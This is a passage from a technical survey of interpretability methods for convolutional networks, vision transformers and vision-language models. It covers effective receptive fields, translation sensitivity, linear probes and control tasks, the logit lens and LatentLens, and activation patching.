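By pool5, the measured field covers about 14% of the area of the theoretical one. The object network gave almost the same widths, including 70.3 pixels at pool5. These widths may be too small, because small occluders can miss redundant parts of the picture.

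Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found a similar gap using derivatives instead of occluders. They define the effective receptive field as the pixels that have a non-negligible effect on a unit, and they explain its small size by counting paths through the layers. A pixel near the centre of the field can affect the unit through many more paths than a pixel at the edge can.

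In the network with three layers of width 3, for example, if every weight is 1 and there are no nonlinear steps, the derivative at each pixel equals the number of paths from that pixel to the unit. Along one dimension, the seven pixels have 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 paths. In two dimensions, the row and column counts multiply, so the central pixel has 49 paths and each corner has one. The nine central pixels have 361 of the 729 paths, about half, although they make up less than a fifth of the field.

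As layers are added, these counts approach a bell curve. For n layers of width k with equal weights, the curve's standard deviation is √(n(k² − 1)/12). With layers of width 3, going from 3 layers to 12 widens the theoretical field from 7 pixels to 25, but the standard deviation only doubles, from 1.4 to 2.8. The effective field therefore grows with depth but fills a shrinking share of the theoretical field.

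Training also changes the size of the effective field. Luo and colleagues trained a network to label every part of a street scene. Its top units had a theoretical field 505 pixels wide, but their effective field was about 100 pixels across before training and almost 150 afterwards. They suggest that late layers may therefore keep more information about position than their theoretical fields imply. They averaged these figures over many inputs because the derivative depends on the picture, so a single photograph can give a field of a different shape.

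### Translation-sensitivity maps

Kauderer-Abrams (2018), in *Quantifying Translation-Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, introduced a heatmap with different axes. Each cell stands for a shift of the whole picture, dx pixels across and dy pixels down, and its colour shows how much that shift changes the network's output:

D(dx, dy) = ‖f(x shifted by dx, dy) − f(x)‖ / M

Here f(x) is the list of class scores, the double bars give the length of the difference between two lists, and M is the median distance between the scores of pictures from different classes. A value of 0 means the shift has no effect on the scores, and a value of 1 means it changes them as much as swapping the picture for one from another class.

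Kauderer-Abrams made the map for a class by averaging the values over many pictures from that class. He then reduced the map to a curve by averaging the values at all shifts of the same length, regardless of direction, so the shifts (5, 0), (0, −5) and (3, 4) all count towards the value at radius 5.

Kauderer-Abrams placed handwritten digits on a black square 40 pixels wide, which left room to move each digit up to 10 pixels in every direction. He trained each network design twice, once on 50,000 centred digits and once on four randomly shifted copies of each of 12,500 digits, so both training sets were the same size. Every network trained on shifted digits was much less sensitive to shifts than any network trained on centred ones. For example, a network with one convolutional layer and no pooling, trained on shifted digits, was less sensitive than one with two convolutional and two pooling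 layers trained on centred digits. Extra layers and wider filters helped a little once the training data included shifts.

Myburgh, Mouton and Davel (2021), in *Tracking Translation Invariance in CNNs*, made similar maps with 441 shifts, from −10 to 10 pixels on each axis. They used cosine similarity instead of distance, and measured it after the last convolutional layer and after the final fully connected layer. They tested networks on the same digits and on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs. Smaller filters made the convolutional output slightly less sensitive to shifts, but on the digits, networks with larger filters had a less sensitive final output. On CIFAR10, filter size made no visible difference to the final output.

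Shrinking the last feature map to a single position made the final output clearly less sensitive on the digits, but changing the map's size had little effect on CIFAR10. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes a systematic influence of map size, while its conclusion describes little effect.

Myburgh and colleagues conclude that the fully connected layers provide most of the invariance, but their measurements support this only weakly. They warn that cosine similarities are not comparable between lists of different lengths, yet in the digit networks the convolutional output has 750 numbers and the final output has 10. A more basic problem is that when a feature map moves with the digit, its values at fixed positions change a great deal, so the similarity is low even though the layer is behaving as an equivariant layer should.

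The same problem affects an earlier experiment by Zeiler and Fergus, who shifted five photographs vertically and measured how much the activations changed. In layer 1, small shifts caused large changes. In layer 7, the changes were smaller and grew roughly in proportion to the shift, and the probability of the correct class was stable. An edge detector at a fixed position gives a different value whenever a different edge falls on it, so the large changes in layer 1 don't show that the layer lost information about the object.

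Zhang's measure removes this ambiguity. He shifts the original activations by the same amount as the picture, then compares them with the new ones. A layer whose activations move exactly with the picture scores zero.

### Why pooling breaks equivariance

Zhang shows the problem with a row of eight values, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, and a pooling layer of width 2 and stride 2. The layer takes the larger value in each pair and gives 0, 1, 0, 1. Shifting the row one step to the left, with the first value moved to the end, gives 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0. Each pair now contains a 1, so the output is 1, 1, 1, 1. The output has lost the pattern, although the input has only shifted by one step.

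This happens because the layer keeps only every second value, so a one-step shift changes which values it keeps. Taking the maximum does not cause the problem. With a stride of 1, the original row gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, and this longer row moves with the input. A two-step shift does no harm because it only moves the original output pattern by one place, giving 1, 0, 1, 0.

The remedy is to blur the longer row before discarding values. If each value is replaced by half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour, the original row gives 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and the shifted row gives 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75. The two outputs still differ, but by much less.

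Zhang tested a VGG classifier in the same way. For each layer, he drew a heatmap showing how far the layer departed from equivariance for every possible shift of a small photograph. All layers before the first subsampling step were perfectly equivariant. After that step, equivariance held only for even shifts, which appeared as a regular pattern of dots on the heatmap. The spacing of the dots doubled at each of the four later subsampling steps.

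Azulay and Weiss showed 1,000 photographs to several classifiers, moved each by one pixel, and found that the top answer changed in up to 30% of cases. One of the networks, InceptionResNetV2, shrinks its grid by a total factor of 60 in each direction, so they expect exact equivariance for only one shift in 3,600. They also trained classifiers on intermediate layers. For classifiers trained on early layers, a one-pixel shift changed the answer less than 5% of the time, and the rate rose with depth.

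*A Mathematical Theory of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Feature Extraction* (2015) proves that features become more translation-invariant in deeper layers, by an amount that the pooling factors control. This seems to conflict with the rise with depth, but the theorem treats pictures as continuous functions, which have no pixel grid, so no shift can fall between grid points. Real networks combine both effects, so a deep layer's features may change little on average but abruptly for some one-pixel shifts.

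The effect of blurring varies. Zhang found that his strongest filter raised ResNet50, another classifier, by 2.1 percentage points in its share of consistent answers, compared with 0.6 for doubling the number of layers. In *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2021), blurring always reduced sensitivity to shifts on handwritten digits, but on CIFAR10 it greatly increased the sensitivity of a network without subsampling.

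### Vision transformers

A vision transformer samples the image coarsely in its first step. As Michaeli and Soudry explain in *Alias-Free ViT* (2025), cutting a picture into patches and turning each into a vector is equivalent to a convolution whose width and stride both equal the patch size. For LLaVA-1.5's encoder, the stride is 14 pixels. If the dog moves 14 pixels to the right on a plain background, each patch now contains what its left-hand neighbour did before, but if it moves only 7, every patch over the dog contains a new combination of pixels.

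Even the 14-pixel move changes the token vectors as well as their positions, because a standard vision transformer adds a learned code for each position to the patch's vector. The same piece of dog therefore gives a different vector in each column. Michaeli and Soudry note that codes for the distance between tokens would avoid this for whole-patch moves, but not for smaller ones.

Michaeli and Soudry tested XCiT, a transformer that also contains some convolutional layers, by shifting photographs and wrapping the edges round. The small version's prediction stayed the same after a random shift of a whole number of pixels 91.4% of the time. When they chose each picture's most damaging shift of up to six pixels in each direction, accuracy fell from 82.0% to 70.9%. They then built a version with blurring before each subsampling step and a form of attention that preserves equivariance. Its predictions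 stayed the same 99.5% of the time, and its accuracy fell only from 81.8% to 81.3%, but training took 487 hours instead of 69.

The type of shift also matters. A plain vision transformer lost more accuracy than any other model tested when shifts moved part of the picture out of view, but it did better than the models that mix attention and convolution when shifts were a fraction of a pixel. It was also at least three times as large as the others, so its design may not be the only reason for these results. All these figures describe the model's answer, which can stay stable even when the layers before it change a lot.

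### What else changes when an object moves

One objection is that moving an object in a photograph always changes something else too. The dog covers a new part of the lawn and uncovers an old one, ends up closer to one edge of the image, and may line up differently with the patch grid. Any of these could cause a change in activation that a researcher attributes to the dog's position.

A uniform background solves the first problem, which is why black frames suit this work. With natural backgrounds, a researcher can vary the dog's position and the scene independently and calculate how much of a unit's variation each one explains. Kharyuk and colleagues use this approach for several simultaneous changes to a picture. The share due to position is

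S(position) = variance of the unit's average activation at each position / total variance

Say a unit's activation has a variance of 10 over all the pictures. If its average activation at each dog position, taken over all the scenes, has a variance of 7, then position alone explains 70% of the variance. The rest comes from the scene or from combinations of scene and position.

Convolutional networks usually pad the image with zeros, and Myburgh and colleagues cite research by Kayhan and van Gemert showing that filters can use these edges to detect absolute location, even far from the border. In his VGG experiment, Zhang removed the borders by making both the image and the convolutions wrap around. Equivariance still failed, at exactly the shifts expected from the strides, so the borders cannot have caused the failure.

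Azulay and Weiss varied the surroundings instead. They moved a cropping window across a larger photograph in one test, shrank the photograph and moved it within a black frame in another, and filled the frame with colours blended from nearby pixels in a third. A one-pixel move changed answers in every test, but how often depended on the set-up. For one copy of ResNet50, the top answer changed in 14% of cases with cropping and 29% with the black frame. Part of that difference may come from shrinking the photograph.

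The effect of an object's alignment with the grid comes from the network rather than the experimenter's procedure, and it also occurs when a photographer moves slightly to one side. To study position without this effect, a researcher can restrict the object's shifts to multiples of the total stride or patch size, then repeat the test with half-steps to measure how much alignment matters.

### When the object leaves the frame

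On LLaVA-1.5's grid, the example dog starts in columns 10 to 15 of 24. After moving nine columns to the right, it touches the right-hand edge and still covers 36 tokens. Each further column removes six tokens, so the dog is gone after a total shift of fifteen columns. It then has no direct influence on any layer or position, and moving it further doesn't change the input.

The model may still answer "dog" if a lead runs out of the frame towards where the dog would be, or if the scene is a kennel. That signal comes from the context. To find the part of a response that depends on the dog's pixels, a researcher can subtract the response to the same scene with the dog outside the frame:

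direct effect at position p = response with the dog at p − response with the dog outside

Moving a real dog and moving a dog in an edited picture can give different results. A real dog outside the frame may still cast a shadow into it, so moving the dog can affect the network by changing the shadow's pixels. In an edited picture, the shadow stays where the editor left it. Cropping also matters, since a model that crops photographs to a square may remove a dog that is visible in the original file.

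The dog stops directly influencing a single unit in a convolutional network once it leaves the unit's theoretical receptive field. Its influence usually becomes negligible well before that, because the effective receptive field is smaller. A plot of the unit's response against the dog's distance shows how this influence declines.

### Channels that follow a goal

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) found activations that tracked an object and then edited them. Their network controls an agent that moves through a maze towards a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner region. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes finds it and sometimes heads for the corner instead.

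A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations. When Mini and colleagues placed the cheese at different points in the same maze, a patch of positive activations appeared at the cheese's location in channel 55 each time. They found 11 channels that followed the cheese this way.

The researchers replaced the values in these 11 channels with values from another maze and checked whether the agent's most likely move changed at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide. Over 200 mazes, the move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the cheese's location. The 11% suggests they also carry some other information that the later layers use.

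In a more direct test, Mini and colleagues created a false cheese signal by setting one of the 32,768 activations at that stage, in channel 55, to +5.5. The agent often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This didn't work for every location, and places far from the usual route to the top-right corner were harder to target.

To measure this, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn, and calculated the average probability per step that the agent would follow the direct path there. In mazes 13 squares wide, the average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. Because the difference compounds with each step, the chance of following a ten-step path without deviating would be 1.3% with the single-channel edit and 2.6% with the 11-channel edit.

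They also subtracted the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Removing this difference during a run made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it a second time did not change how often the agent did so.

Placing real cheese on a square attracted the agent more strongly than any edit to the channels. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other ways of tracking the cheese that they did not find. Their method would easily miss some of these, because they chose the 11 channels by eye, looking for a patch that moved. A channel that encoded the cheese's column in the size of its activations, as cell D does for the dog, would show no moving patch in its heatmap.

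## The case for reading the object out of the activations

Researchers who use probes count an object as encoded wherever a simple model can recover it from the activations. A probe trained to predict the cheese's column could find the kind of channel that Mini and colleagues would have missed when inspecting channels by eye.

The main advantage of this approach is that it can find information that doesn't affect the model's current answer. If someone asks a vision-language model what colour the sofa is, the answer may stay the same even if we hide the dog next to the sofa or replace the activations at the dog's tokens. The original activations may still describe the dog, and the model may need that description to answer a different question. When the question follows the image, it doesn't affect the activations at the visual tokens, so a probe's map of those tokens holds for any question.

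Probes are also more specific than a map of changed activations, because a researcher can train one probe for the dog's presence, another for its breed and a third for the column it occupies.

### Training a probe

A linear probe computes

y = Wh + b

Here h is the activation in one cell, y contains one score for each possible answer, and training sets the numbers in W and b. In LLaVA-1.5, h has 4,096 numbers, so the score for "dog" is a weighted sum of those numbers plus a constant. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one.

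To make a map, a researcher starts with photographs in which someone has outlined the dogs, and labels each visual token by whether its patch overlaps a dog. They run the network on these photographs, save the activations from one layer, and adjust W and b until the probe's predictions fit the labels as well as possible. They then apply the probe at all 576 positions of a new photograph. Repeating this with a separate probe for each layer gives a score for every cell of the map. A cell's colour can show the probability of "dog" in one photograph or the probe's accuracy over many.

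The researcher has to test the probe on photographs it was not trained on. A linear probe with 4,096 weights and a constant can sort almost any 4,097 activations into two groups without error, even if the labels are random, so a perfect score on the training data may mean nothing. The researcher should also split the data by photograph rather than by token, because neighbouring tokens have a lot in common. For their position probes, Schaumlöffel and colleagues used 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing.

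Accuracy also needs to be compared with the chance level. The example dog covers 36 of 576 tokens, so a probe that always answers "no dog" is right for 94% of them. One remedy is to use equal numbers of examples from each class, which makes the chance level 50%.

*Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used balanced sets of 1,000 images to test whether a prompt changes how a model represents the objects in a picture. The prompt came before the image, so the visual tokens could attend to it. At each layer, a probe used an object's tokens to predict whether the prompt referred to that object. Accuracy was close to chance (50%) in the early layers and peaked in the middle to late ones. Without a prompt that set a task, accuracy stayed at chance in every layer, so the probes could not have been getting the answer from the pictures alone, for example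 by learning that prompts usually refer to the largest object.

Picking the best cell from a large map raises the apparent accuracy. If 576 probes each guess at random on 1,000 balanced test images, the best will score about 55%. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) uses pictures of diagrams to test LLaVA-1.5 and another model, and reports the accuracy for each layer and patch as well as the highest accuracy in each layer. It counts a property as readable only if its accuracy passes a threshold. On one set of diagrams, every property passed in the vision encoder and stayed readable at the image positions of the language model. On a synthetic set, most properties in one category did not pass in the encoder, so results for the same encoder can depend on the pictures used.

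### Control tasks

A probe may succeed because it has learned the task, rather than because the network has already computed the answer. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if an activation preserves everything about the input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. For example, a photograph's pixels contain all the information about the dog that the network could extract, so a large enough probe trained on them would be another image classifier. The definition of "encoded" therefore needs the word "simple."

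Hewitt and Liang gave probes a task with random answers to measure how much a probe can learn on its own. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to predict each word's part of speech, choosing among 45 tags. For the control task, they assigned each word a random tag and kept it the same everywhere the word appeared. A probe can only do well on this task by memorising which word has which tag. Selectivity is their name for the accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus the accuracy on the control task.

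| Probe and layer of ELMo | Part-of-speech accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small network with 1,000 hidden units, layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Small network with 10 hidden units, layer 1 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The linear probe and the network with 1,000 hidden units label parts of speech almost equally well, but the network is much better at memorising random tags. Its high accuracy on parts of speech is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo. Layer 1 looks slightly better than layer 2 by accuracy but clearly worse by selectivity, possibly because probes can identify individual words more easily in layer 1. A heatmap of probe accuracy could therefore mislead if some layers make memorising easier.

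*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects to this design. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences, yet in the control task it always has the same tag. The best model for the control task memorises a list, which makes the task unlike the real one, so it is unclear how much a performance gap between the two reveals.

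The design also doesn't transfer directly to pictures, because visual tokens don't repeat as words do. One possible substitute is to give each of the 576 grid positions a random label and test whether a probe can learn the labels. If it can, a probe trained to detect dogs on the same layer could be succeeding partly by learning that dogs tend to be near the middle of photos.

### Reading an agent's plans square by square

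Another control is to train the same kind of probe on the network's raw input. If that probe does much worse, the network must have done part of the extraction itself. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) used this control on an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. Each of the agent's three layers has 32 numbers for every square of the board.

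For each square, one set of probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. The smaller probes read only the 32 numbers at that square, so they had 32 × 5 = 160 weights. The larger ones also read the eight surrounding squares and had 1,440 weights. Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 games played on levels from a separate collection.

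The correct answer for most squares was often "never", so plain accuracy would have been misleading, and Bush and colleagues used the macro F1 score instead. It scores each of the five possible answers on what share of the probe's predictions of that answer are right and what share of the true cases the probe finds, then averages the five scores. A probe that always predicts "never" can't score more than 0.2 out of 1.

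Probes on the agent's activations scored far higher than probes on the raw board. Including the surrounding squares helped the raw-board probes considerably but made little difference to the probes on the agent. The agent therefore seems to store what will happen at a square in the cell for that square. Scores were similar in all three layers, which Bush and colleagues take as a sign that the agent refines a plan from layer to layer.

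Reading the activations suits this case because the labels describe moves that the agent hasn't made yet. Those moves aren't visible on the board, so there is nothing there to hide or shift. When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, sometimes with one missing. The researchers also changed the activations during play and steered the agent towards plans they had chosen.

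### The logit lens

A language model already contains a set of linear readers, one for each word or part of a word in its vocabulary. Its output layer multiplies the final activation by a matrix U, which has a row for each vocabulary item, and the item with the highest score is the most likely next word. The logit lens applies this step to a cell in an earlier layer:

p(l, i) = softmax(U · LN(h(l, i)))

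LN is the rescaling that the model normally applies just before its output layer. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) includes this step in its formula, while Neo and colleagues omit it from theirs. The calculation gives a probability for every vocabulary item in every cell and needs no labelled pictures or training. *PatchLens* (2026) describes the usual display, a heatmap over layers and positions in which each cell shows its top word and a number such as that word's probability.

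A writer known as nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020. According to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), decoding GPT-2's layers with it gives predictions that move fairly steadily towards the model's final answer. It was less obvious that the method would work at the visual tokens of a model like LLaVA-1.5, because such a model isn't trained to predict words there.

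Neo and colleagues tried reading the object out of the activations for 170 photographs, each with an object covering 20,000 to 30,000 square pixels. For each photograph, they picked the layer that worked best and measured the share of the object's patches whose top word was the correct class word. The share averaged 23.7%, and the best layer averaged 25.7 out of 33. At that rate, eight or nine of the example dog's 36 tokens would decode to "dog". For Qwen2-VL-2B, a smaller model from another family, the average share was only 6.5%.

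Choosing the best layer for each photograph raises these figures, because no single layer has to work for every photograph. But the scoring is also strict. On a patterned sweater, some patches decoded to "cross" and "diam", which is probably the start of "diamond". Those words describe the pattern correctly but would count as failures if the class word were "sweater". In another picture, the decoded words included "year" and "month" in Chinese and Korean.

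Words for different objects also appear at different depths. In an example from *Encoded but Unused* (2026), the tokens for a plate were uninformative until the middle layers, where they began to decode to "plate", "white" and "round". The words for a hat and a bowl ranked highly from the earliest layers.

The logit lens can miss information because it reads every layer as if it represented things the way the output layer does. Suppose a network has two numbers per cell. Layer 10 records a dog in the first number, but the output layer reads dogs only from the second. A probe trained on layer 10 would find every dog, while the logit lens would find none. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reports that the logit lens works poorly on several language models, including GPT-Neo and BLOOM, and that in GPT-Neo it favours some vocabulary items over others until the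 very end of the network. The tuned lens is meant to correct this by training a separate linear adjustment for each layer.

### LatentLens

Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTLENS*, compare visual tokens with the intermediate activations of words instead of with the output layer. They ran about three million photograph captions through the language model and saved each word's activation at several layers, keeping at most 20 versions of any vocabulary item. To read a visual token, they find the saved activations with the highest cosine similarity to its activation and return the words and captions these came from. For example, a patch showing a clock might match the word "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks".

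They compared LatentLens with the logit lens and a method they call EmbeddingLens, which compares each visual token with the vectors that represent words before the first layer. Another AI model, GPT-5, judged the results using the picture with the patch marked and the five best words from one of the methods. It counted the token as interpretable if at least one word named something visible in the marked region, a related idea, or something elsewhere in the picture. On 1,020 examples that people had also judged, GPT-5's agreement with them was 0.68 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

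Across 15 vision-language models, GPT-5 judged 68% of visual tokens interpretable with LatentLens, 32% with EmbeddingLens and 24% with the logit lens. In the nine models that Krojer and colleagues assembled, the logit lens stayed below 25% in the early layers but reached 60% to 80% near the end in some models. The tuned lens didn't improve on the logit lens. LatentLens stayed mostly between 60% and 85% across all layers. A map made with the logit lens could therefore suggest that meaning appears only late in the network, even though it is readable from the start.

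Krojer and colleagues also found a likely reason. Visual tokens entering the language model were most similar to word activations from its middle layers, often layer 8 or 16, rather than to those from the same early stage. A method based on the model's input or output vocabulary therefore compares them with the wrong word representations.

The 68% can't be compared directly with the 23.7% of Neo and colleagues, who counted only exact class words on object patches. The comparison between the three methods may also favor LatentLens somewhat. Its words all come from photo captions, so many name things common in photographs, such as sky or buildings, and five such words have a fair chance of matching something in a picture. The logit lens can also return punctuation marks and word fragments. Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of captions may influence the results. One way to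 measure this influence would be to give the judge descriptions from the wrong pictures and see how often it accepts them.

Luck is unlikely to explain all of LatentLens's matches. When Krojer and colleagues used pictures of printed text, the best matches were the exact words in the picture. For a patch showing the word "couch", the logit lens instead gave "potato", a plausible next word.

### When patches decode to punctuation

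Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Overwrites Vision*, found a similar problem with the logit lens in layers 26 to 28. In examples from four photographs, patches decoded to a comma, "a", "in", "by" or "and". They attribute this to training that pushes visual tokens too close to the model's representation of text, so general patterns of language obscure the visual details.

To test this, they collected the vectors of words in captions and calculated their principal components, the directions along which these vectors vary most. They then removed the top few components from the visual tokens:

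v′ = v − Σⱼ ((v − m) · kⱼ) kⱼ

Here v is a visual token's vector, m is the average text vector, and each kⱼ is a component to remove. After this step, the same patches decoded to words such as "bench", "deck" and "refrigerator". Saini and colleagues show only 11 patches and don't say how often either result occurs. This is compatible with Neo and colleagues' finding, because even in the best layer, the class word wasn't the top decoded word for about three quarters of the object patches in LLaVA-1.5.

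Subtracting components can't add information about a refrigerator to a vector. If the word appears when the lens reads the reduced vector, the original vector must already have contained that information, but the lens ranked punctuation above the word. Saini and colleagues also trained linear probes to recognise 80 kinds of object, and these did better at every layer when the components were removed. A linear probe could learn to ignore the unwanted directions, but with limited training data and a penalty on large weights, it may not. Another explanation for the punctuation is that late layers compute a next-word prediction, even at positions where the model never uses it.

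### Training a model to produce good maps

Researchers can also train a vision-language model so that its logit-lens maps match the objects in a picture. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, added a term to the usual training objective, which only rewards correct words in the answer. For a picture containing a dog, the new term is

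L = −(1/|D|) Σ log p(dog | s), summed over tokens s in D
  − (1/|B|) Σ log(1 − p(dog | s)), summed over tokens s in B

D is the set of visual tokens inside a box around the dog, B is the set of all other visual tokens, and p(dog | s) is the probability that the logit lens gives "dog" at token s in the last layer. Training minimizes L, which in the dog example raises the probability of "dog" at the 36 tokens in D and lowers it at the 540 tokens in B.

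The new term made the maps much sharper, tripling the ratio of the average score inside the object's box to the average over the whole picture. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki also used the maps to outline objects described by a phrase. On one standard collection, the overlap between Qwen2.5-VL-7B's outlines and the correct ones was 65.1% with ordinary fine-tuning and 71.2% with the new term.

After such training, a good map is no longer independent evidence of how the model represents objects. Neo and colleagues found "dog"-like words on object patches, which was informative because nobody had trained the model to put them there. In a model trained this way, a bright region over the dog shows mainly that the training worked. This is a serious concern in the last layer because no later layer uses its activations at the visual tokens, and the model takes its answer from other positions. A model could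 therefore have perfect last-layer maps without using them.

Better evidence comes from tasks that don't use the map. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki asked the models to write the coordinates of an object's centre, for kinds of object that were not in the training data. The median error for LLaVA-1.5 was 12.95 pixels with ordinary fine-tuning and 9.21 with the new term. Qwen2.5-VL improved less, from 6.95 to 6.30. On yes-or-no questions about whether an object was present, Qwen2.5-VL scored 86.8% before fine-tuning on a different task, 86.3% after ordinary fine-tuning and 87.9% with the new term. The extra training therefore changed more than the maps, probably because it also altered earlier layers that the answer depends on, but these results don't show that a particular bright patch explains a particular answer.

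### What a low score can mean

If a probe for dogs does no better than chance at some cell, the simplest explanation is that the cell holds no information about dogs. But the information may be there in a form the probe can't read.

A linear probe can miss an object that the activations encode nonlinearly. For example, the activations at one layer and position might include two numbers, each either 1 or −1, that are equal when the object is a dog and different otherwise. If all four combinations are equally common, neither number predicts the dog on its own, and no linear probe can classify more than three of the four combinations correctly. Their product does identify the dog, since it is 1 when the numbers are equal and −1 when they differ. A more flexible probe could learn this rule, but it could also learn more of the task on its own, which is the problem that control tasks are meant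 to expose.

A probe may also miss information that the activations contain. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) used grey photographs of objects that have a typical colour, such as yellow for a banana. In the vision encoders of two vision-language models, Molmo and mPLUG-Owl, linear probes were poor at identifying the object and its typical colour, yet both became easier to decode again inside the language model. The language model could have supplied the colour from its general knowledge once it had recognised the object, but the object's identity could only have come from the encoder, which must have passed it on in a form that the probes read poorly. The study also averaged the activations over all patches before probing, which may have hidden information that only a few patches held.

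This lets researchers rule out the possibility that information about the picture is missing from a whole layer. If they find information in a later layer that could only have come through an earlier one, the earlier layer must have contained it. The same reasoning doesn't work for a single cell, because attention may have brought the information from another position.

A claim that the object is absent from a cell is more convincing when several readers have failed to find it there, though their failure can't prove the claim. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) adds another reader by turning the language model itself into a linear probe controlled by a prompt, so a researcher can look for a different property by changing the prompt instead of training a new probe. A cell can also affect the model's answer even when a probe scores poorly on it. In transformers that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability,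 and Vice Versa* (2025) found that linear probes could barely read the count from object tokens in the middle layers, yet swapping the activations at those tokens could change the answer.

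## The case for exchanging activations between two runs

A probe can read information that later layers never use. On a stricter view, a cell encodes the dog only if changing its activation changes the network's behavior. Researchers test this with activation patching (also called causal tracing or interchange intervention), which copies an activation from one run of the network into another.

The stricter view fits what people usually want from an explanation. If someone asks why a model said a photograph contained a dog, a cell that had no effect on the answer isn't part of the reason. Patching also works on a single photograph and needs no training. Because it doesn't depend on reading the activation, it can find cells that affect the answer even when probes fail on them, such as the object tokens in the counting transformers.

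### Three runs and a ratio

Suppose the question is "Is there a dog in the image?" and the response is the probability of "Yes". In the clean run, the researcher gives the network the original photograph and saves its activations. In the corrupted run, the network gets a damaged version of the photograph, which lowers the probability. The patched run uses the damaged photograph again, but the researcher overwrites one cell with the activation saved from the clean run and lets the later layers compute as usual. The result is

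recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the three probabilities are 0.90 (clean), 0.20 (corrupted) and 0.55 (patched), the recovery is 0.35 / 0.70 = 0.5, so restoring that one cell recovers half of the lost probability. A recovery of 0 means the restored activation made no difference, and 1 means it brought the probability back to its clean value.

Recovery can also fall below 0 or above 1. If the patched probability is 0.13, the recovery is −0.1, so the clean activation made the correct answer less likely. Some parts of a network have this effect. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) discusses two such attention heads in GPT-2 small. A head is one of several attention calculations that a layer makes in parallel. If the patched probability is 0.97, the recovery is 1.1. This can happen when part of the network lowers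 the probability of the correct answer in the clean run, but the damage to the photograph disables that part while the restored cell supports the answer at full strength.

The ratio is unreliable when the damage has little effect. If the damage lowers the probability only from 0.90 to 0.88, an increase of 0.01 counts as a recovery of 0.5.

### Filling the map

Each patched run gives the colour of one cell. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, colouring every cell at the visual tokens would take 18,432 patched runs for one photograph, compared with 577 runs to hide each patch in turn. Researchers reduce the number of runs by restoring groups of cells together, such as all 36 dog tokens in one layer.

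Researchers also choose how much to restore at a given layer and position. Copying the full activation h(l, i) restores everything that has accumulated at position i up to layer l. Copying only the attention output a(l, i) or the feed-forward (MLP) output f(l, i) restores just what that step adds at layer l.

The model's design determines some of the results in advance. If the two runs differ only in the picture, the question's words enter the language model as the same vectors both times, so restoring them at the input gives a recovery of 0. Restoring all the visual tokens at the input gives 1, because the picture reaches the language model only through them. Restoring the last token's full activation in the last layer also gives 1, because the model computes its answer from that activation. Any such map therefore shows high recovery at the visual tokens in the input and at the last token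 in the last layer. The map can still show at what depth the influence moves between them and which positions it passes through.

### Restoring, ablating and blocking a route

Restoring a clean activation at one location tests whether that location is enough to recover the answer, and ablating the activation there tests whether the answer depends on it. The two tests can give different results, as in a hypothetical model with two dog-detecting cells.

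| How the model uses the two cells | Recovery from restoring one | Share of the response lost by ablating one |
|---|---|---|
| Either cell is enough | 1 | 0 |
| It needs both cells | 0 | 1 |
| Each cell adds half | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A researcher who only ablated single cells would conclude that the first model uses neither cell, and would reach the same conclusion about the second model by only restoring single cells. A restored cell is also "enough" only in combination with whatever survives in the corrupted run, including the undamaged question.

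The exchange also works in reverse. Copying an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run is a form of ablation that uses a replacement value the network computed for another input.

Attention knockout tests the direct link between two positions rather than the contents of either, so it leaves the activations at both in place. To stop position i from drawing on position j, the researcher sets the attention weight between them to zero, as the causal mask does for later positions. The remaining weights grow so that they still sum to one.

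For example, a researcher could block the last token from attending to the 36 dog tokens. If the answer stays the same, the last token can get its information another way, perhaps from the word "dog" in the question, which can attend to the dog tokens. Blocking this attention in a single layer may also have little effect because the next layer can carry the same information, so blocking it in several neighbouring layers at once is a stronger test.

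### From facts to objects

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to find where a language model recalls facts. They drew on work by Vig and colleagues, who had applied causal mediation analysis to language models. This analysis measures how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable.

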